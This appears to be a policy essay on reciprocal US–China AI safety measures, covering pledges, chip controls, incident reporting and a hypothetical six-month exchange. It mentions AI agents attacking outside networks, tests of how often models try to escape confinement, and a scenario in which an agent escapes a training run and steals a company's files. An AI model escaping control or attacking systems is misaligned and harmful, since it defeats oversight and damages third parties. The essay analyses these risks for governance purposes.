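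Beijing's objections concern status and motive. The Communist Party newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China through technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Romero also attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi, but this is second-hand. In November, China's Foreign Ministry objected to "exclusive groupings" over the San Francisco Declaration, and coordination among democracies seems to be another. Cui Fan, a Chinese economist whom Global Times interviewed, thought Washington wanted the two countries to manage risks jointly while it kept its technological advantage, a fair description of what Amodei proposed.

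A more basic obstacle, according to *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026), is that Chinese officials have little reason to slow down to prevent a crisis they do not expect soon, especially while Chinese companies are trying to catch up. These companies are also working on recursive self-improvement, but they have less computing power and think the dangerous stage is still far away. Officials seem to share this view and worry more about political content and social stability.

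American analysts mostly fear that China would exploit American restraint. A preprint from Belgium's KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, summarised by The New Indian Express, models a race between a leader and a laggard. In some conditions both would pause, and in others both would race. In a third case, each would prefer to pause but fears that the other will not. In the fourth, which the researchers call "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it, as these analysts fear.

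A simple example shows what could change the laggard's choice. Suppose China values winning the race at 100 and a pause by both countries at 30. If only the United States pauses, China has a 60% chance of winning and a 15% chance of a catastrophe that it values at −100. Racing is then worth 60 minus 15, or 45, which is more than the 30 from a joint pause, so China races.

If Chinese leaders came to value the catastrophe at −300, racing would be worth only 15 and they would pause. Chip controls that cut China's chance of winning to 40% would also work, because racing would then be worth 25. But if China expected the same controls to keep it in second place throughout the pause, it might value the pause at only 20, and it would race. The controls reduce what China could gain from an agreement as well as from cheating. This favours Goldstein and Salib's approach of using throttling as a bargaining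 threat.

According to The New Indian Express, the preprint found that the laggard stops sprinting when its fear of catastrophe grows, not when its chip supply falls. The example suggests that chips can matter too, but the finding strengthens the case for sharing evidence of accidents. Detailed records of a failure are more likely to change Beijing's estimate of the danger than an American chief executive's description of one.

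### Pledges that answered another party, and pledges that did not

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had arranged. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks, to define what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. One of the sixteen, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), was Chinese. The companies signed a shared text at the same time, so none was responding to a step another had already taken.

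Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed their own safety commitments that December through an industry alliance with close government ties. They promised to set up safety teams, test models before release and protect data and infrastructure. The commitments overlap a good deal with the Seoul text, so the drafters had probably read it. But the companies did not promise anything in return for American restraint, and they left out the Seoul promise to set limits they would not exceed.

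China's AI Safety Governance Framework came out in September 2024, between the two sets of company pledges. A government standards committee wrote it to carry out Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, and a second version in September 2025 put more emphasis on loss of human control. The framework appeared around the same time as Western safety frameworks but was not a response to them. It can still help an exchange, because Chinese officials can cite their own text when they accept a similar rule. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, point to recent guidance from a Chinese technical committee, which publicly assessed the weaknesses of Chinese models, as a sign that Beijing is taking the risks more seriously.

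OpenAI's promise of September 2026 was clearly a response to Amodei. After he published his essay, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators with employee-level access, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Elon Musk, whose company competes with theirs, wrote "Dario is right" but promised nothing. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between Trump and six technology companies later that month, encouraged similar steps across the industry, according to Amodei.

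The companies have found this promise hard to keep in full. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that they have let evaluators in but have not shown them everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. The evaluators' independence is also in doubt. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, and argues that Amodei's rules would protect large companies from new competitors. Bank examiners, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, work for the government, not the bank. An evaluator paid by an American company would reassure Beijing even less than it reassures the American public.

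### Six candidate steps

The table compares six steps that one government could take and invite the other to match.

| Step | What the other side could observe | What a false promise would gain | How fast a government could reverse it | Who has legal power over the companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish pre-release test results | The reports, and any model that outsiders can test themselves | A better reputation and an easier release | At the next release | China through registration; Washington mostly by consent |
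| Report serious incidents | Notices, and attacks on outside victims | Secrecy, plus the other side's warnings | At once, though it could not take back notices already sent | California and China require some reports; the US has no general federal rule |
| Secure model weights | Audits, leaks and published models | Lower security spending | In weeks, except for weights already public | Beijing broadly; Washington through contracts and export rules |
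| Limit autonomous cyber operations | Traces of intrusions, but rarely a human's approval | Faster and wider spying or sabotage | Within hours | Each government over its own agencies |
| Ease or tighten chip controls | Published rules and some of the trade | Little from the rule itself; more from lax enforcement or smuggling | In days, except for chips already delivered | The US Commerce Department; Beijing over its buyers |
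| Slow automated AI research | Construction and power use, but not the research | Possibly a lasting lead | The same day, but without recovering lost time | Beijing probably; Washington has no clear general power |

American officials showed in June 2026 that they have more power over AI companies than they had used before. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Anthropic complied by suspending both models entirely for several weeks, and OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that its capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's models, as Fortune (2026) reported. But export-control law covers who may obtain a technology, and it does not obviously let the government limit how fast a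 company trains a model for its own use in the United States. Washington could therefore keep a promise about releases more easily than one about research.

#### Test results and incidents

Chan notes that the Chinese government already makes companies register most new public-facing models and pass tests before releasing them. It could therefore publish the results without a new law, although the current tests mainly cover political content and social risks. Bessent's plan in November was to exchange testing methods, which would not commit either government to publishing how its companies' models performed.

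Checking the other country's reports would be easier for the United States than for China. Several Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough computing power can run the model and repeat a test. MacCarthy and Schonander cite an evaluation that found a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did. Chinese testers cannot repeat tests this freely on the leading American models, whose weights are secret. Anthropic has barred access from China and, since September 2025, has also barred majority Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. Washington might have to let a few Chinese testers use American models under supervision, or accept that Beijing would trust the American reports less.

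Incident reports would cover failures that occur before release, while companies are still training or testing a model. OpenAI has published a framework for disclosing misbehavior by its models, though Shultz complains that it contains convenient exceptions. California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to state officials, but those officials have no direct channel to the Chinese government. A government that underreported incidents would avoid some embarrassment but gain no military advantage. However, a month without notices may mean either that no incidents occurred or that a company hid one.

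#### Weights and cyber operations

Each country already has a selfish reason to protect its best models from theft. Matching steps would also benefit the other country, because a terrorist group that stole an American model could use it against China. However, Chinese companies that publish their weights would have to give up a way of attracting users to secure them. Beijing would probably see this as a much larger sacrifice than OpenAI improving its security. American demands for security also come with a demand to stop distillation, the training of one company's model on another's outputs, and this would mainly affect Chinese companies.

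The two governments could order their own agencies not to let AI attack foreign networks without a person's approval. Neither needs legislation to do so, but both might want to use the capability. The Council on Foreign Relations article cites reports that Anthropic had placed about six engineers at the National Security Agency to work on offensive AI cyber operations. Private security firms could find traces of an attack, as they did after the 2015 promise on commercial theft, but those traces would seldom show whether an officer had approved it. Speed might be better evidence, because if software broke into hundreds of unrelated networks within a few minutes and chose new targets as it went, a person probably had not approved each one.

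#### Chips

Chip controls are the easiest step for both sides to see, because the Commerce Department publishes its rules. In December 2025 Trump loosened them by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, the clearest recent case of an American concession that won nothing for AI safety. Chris McGuire, a former White House security official, warned that the sales would triple the AI computing power China added the following year, according to AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'*. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) argued that the United States got little in return for chips that China did not want. The concession brought no Chinese restraint, and Beijing's guidance held up purchases, so few chips were sold at first.

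Tarun Chhabra, an Anthropic official, told a Senate committee that month that access to chips and the tools for making them was the most significant controllable factor in whether China closed the gap (Chhabra (2025)). His company would benefit from weaker Chinese competition, but many independent analysts agree that computing power matters a great deal. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* argues that export rules should keep America's total computing power ahead instead of keeping each exported chip a generation behind (Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026)). A limit on the total computing power sold to China would suit a reciprocal exchange, because Washington could raise it slightly after a Chinese step and otherwise leave it unchanged. Washington could stop future sales but could not recover chips already sold.

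#### Automated research

Slowing automated research would address the danger Amodei worries about most, but it is the hardest promise to check. The New Indian Express column objects to his comparison with the US–Soviet limits on missiles, because satellites could count missiles but cannot show what a data centre's computers are doing. Embedded evaluators could see this, but each country would have to admit evaluators the other trusted.

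The Continuations blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* suggests that the two countries limit how many gigawatts of new data centres they build. Satellites can photograph a large building site, and its power lines and cooling equipment help analysts estimate its capacity. The cap would be only a rough way to slow research, because a company could still move its existing computers from serving customers to automated research, and better algorithms would let it do more with the same electricity. The cap would also preserve whatever lead the United States had when it began, an outcome Goldstein and Salib expect Beijing to refuse.

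### A six-month exchange

Publishing test results is the safest first step. Each model release produces new results to compare, and the government that moves first loses little if the other does not respond. Suppose the United States moves first on 1 March 2027 under the following rules.

| Part of the exchange | Rule |
|---|---|
| First step | The US government publishes "escape tests" of each new frontier model from five American companies a week before release. The tests measure how often a model tries to leave the computers that confine it. |
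| Announcement | The president tells Xi privately the day before, then explains the purpose in public and gives an expiry date of 31 August. |
| Response window | 60 days, until 30 April. |
| Evidence of reciprocation | Similar reports on new models from at least two leading Chinese companies, with the model's version, the method, the number of attempts and the failures. |
| Second step | From 15 May, each government warns the other within 72 hours of learning that a model from one of its companies has attacked outside computers. |
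| Stopping rule | Both steps lapse on 31 August unless the governments renew them. Before then, either may suspend the warnings if two independent kinds of evidence point to a concealed incident and the other government has had 14 days to explain. |

The five companies would have to agree to this, because no federal law clearly requires them to publish such tests. The president would also need to propose the warnings in the March announcement, so that Beijing would know what would follow if it responded.

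In March, the American government reports that a new model tried to escape in 3 of 200 attempts. The result embarrasses the company, which makes the report more believable. On 20 April, a Chinese agency publishes tests of two models without mentioning the United States. This counts as reciprocation because the rules require comparable reports, not an acknowledgement. American researchers download one of the models, repeat the tests and get similar results. The warnings begin on 15 May, and in late August the two governments renew both steps for another six months.

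If China had published nothing by 30 April, Washington would have continued its reports until August, as Osgood advised, but would not have started the warnings.

The 72-hour limit starts when a government learns of an incident, which may be some time after the attack. OpenAI needed about a week to work out that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. The rule would therefore work only if companies also had to tell their governments promptly.

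#### The same exchange with a false alarm and a concealed violation

Suppose that on 1 June an AI agent locks the files of a hospital network in Ohio. Investigators find that it ran on a Chinese company's model, and Beijing has sent no warning. Members of Congress demand that the president end the exchange.

The first clue, that the model was involved in an attack, is weaker evidence of concealment than it seems. Suppose one in ten such attacks comes from an incident that a Chinese company has concealed, and the company's own model is involved in 90% of those. Suppose also that criminals use the model in 20% of all other attacks because it is free. Out of 1,000 attacks, the model would be involved in 90 that came from concealed incidents and 180 that did not. The chance that Beijing has hidden something is therefore only one in three, so retaliating at once would be a mistake two times out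 of three.

On 2 June, Washington uses the channel to ask for an explanation. Ten days later, a hosting company's records show that criminals had downloaded the model and run it on rented servers in another country. The president announces that the Chinese company was not responsible, and the warnings continue. If he had suspended them on the first day, Beijing would have known it was innocent and might have retaliated against what looked like an American breach.

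On 20 June an agent does escape from a Chinese company's training run and copies files from a shipping company in Rotterdam. The Chinese company tells Beijing on 22 June. A warning is due by 25 June, but Beijing doesn't send one. On 5 August a security firm hired by the shipping company publishes findings that the agent ran on the Chinese company's model and connected from that company's computers.

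Suppose the second finding would appear in 80% of concealed incidents but only 2% of other attacks. Of the 90 concealed incidents in the earlier count, 72 would show both clues, compared with about 4 of the 180 other attacks. When both clues appear, the chance of a concealed incident is therefore about 95%, assuming the clues are independent. But a skilled attacker who wanted to frame the company could break into its computers and fake both at once, which is why the rules still give Beijing 14 days to explain.

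Washington asks about the incident on 6 August, and Beijing denies everything but provides no records. On 20 August Washington suspends its warnings and offers to resume them if Beijing explains the incident. It continues to publish test results until 31 August because Beijing has kept that part of the exchange. By then Beijing has avoided embarrassment for six weeks and may have received one or two American warnings without sending its own. Washington has lost very little, and both governments know more about how the other behaves under pressure.

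After wrongly suspecting China in June, American officials might hesitate to accuse it again in August, and Beijing could cite the hospital case as proof that they blame China for everything. But the president's public correction in June would make the second accusation more credible.

A concealed violation would have done more harm if the second step had been a promise to halve the pace of automated research. A Chinese company that secretly worked at full speed from 25 June to 20 August would have done eight weeks of work while its American rivals did four, gaining a month, or more if its AI was speeding up its own improvement. The United States also might not have found out by August, because no shipping company in Rotterdam would have had reason to investigate.
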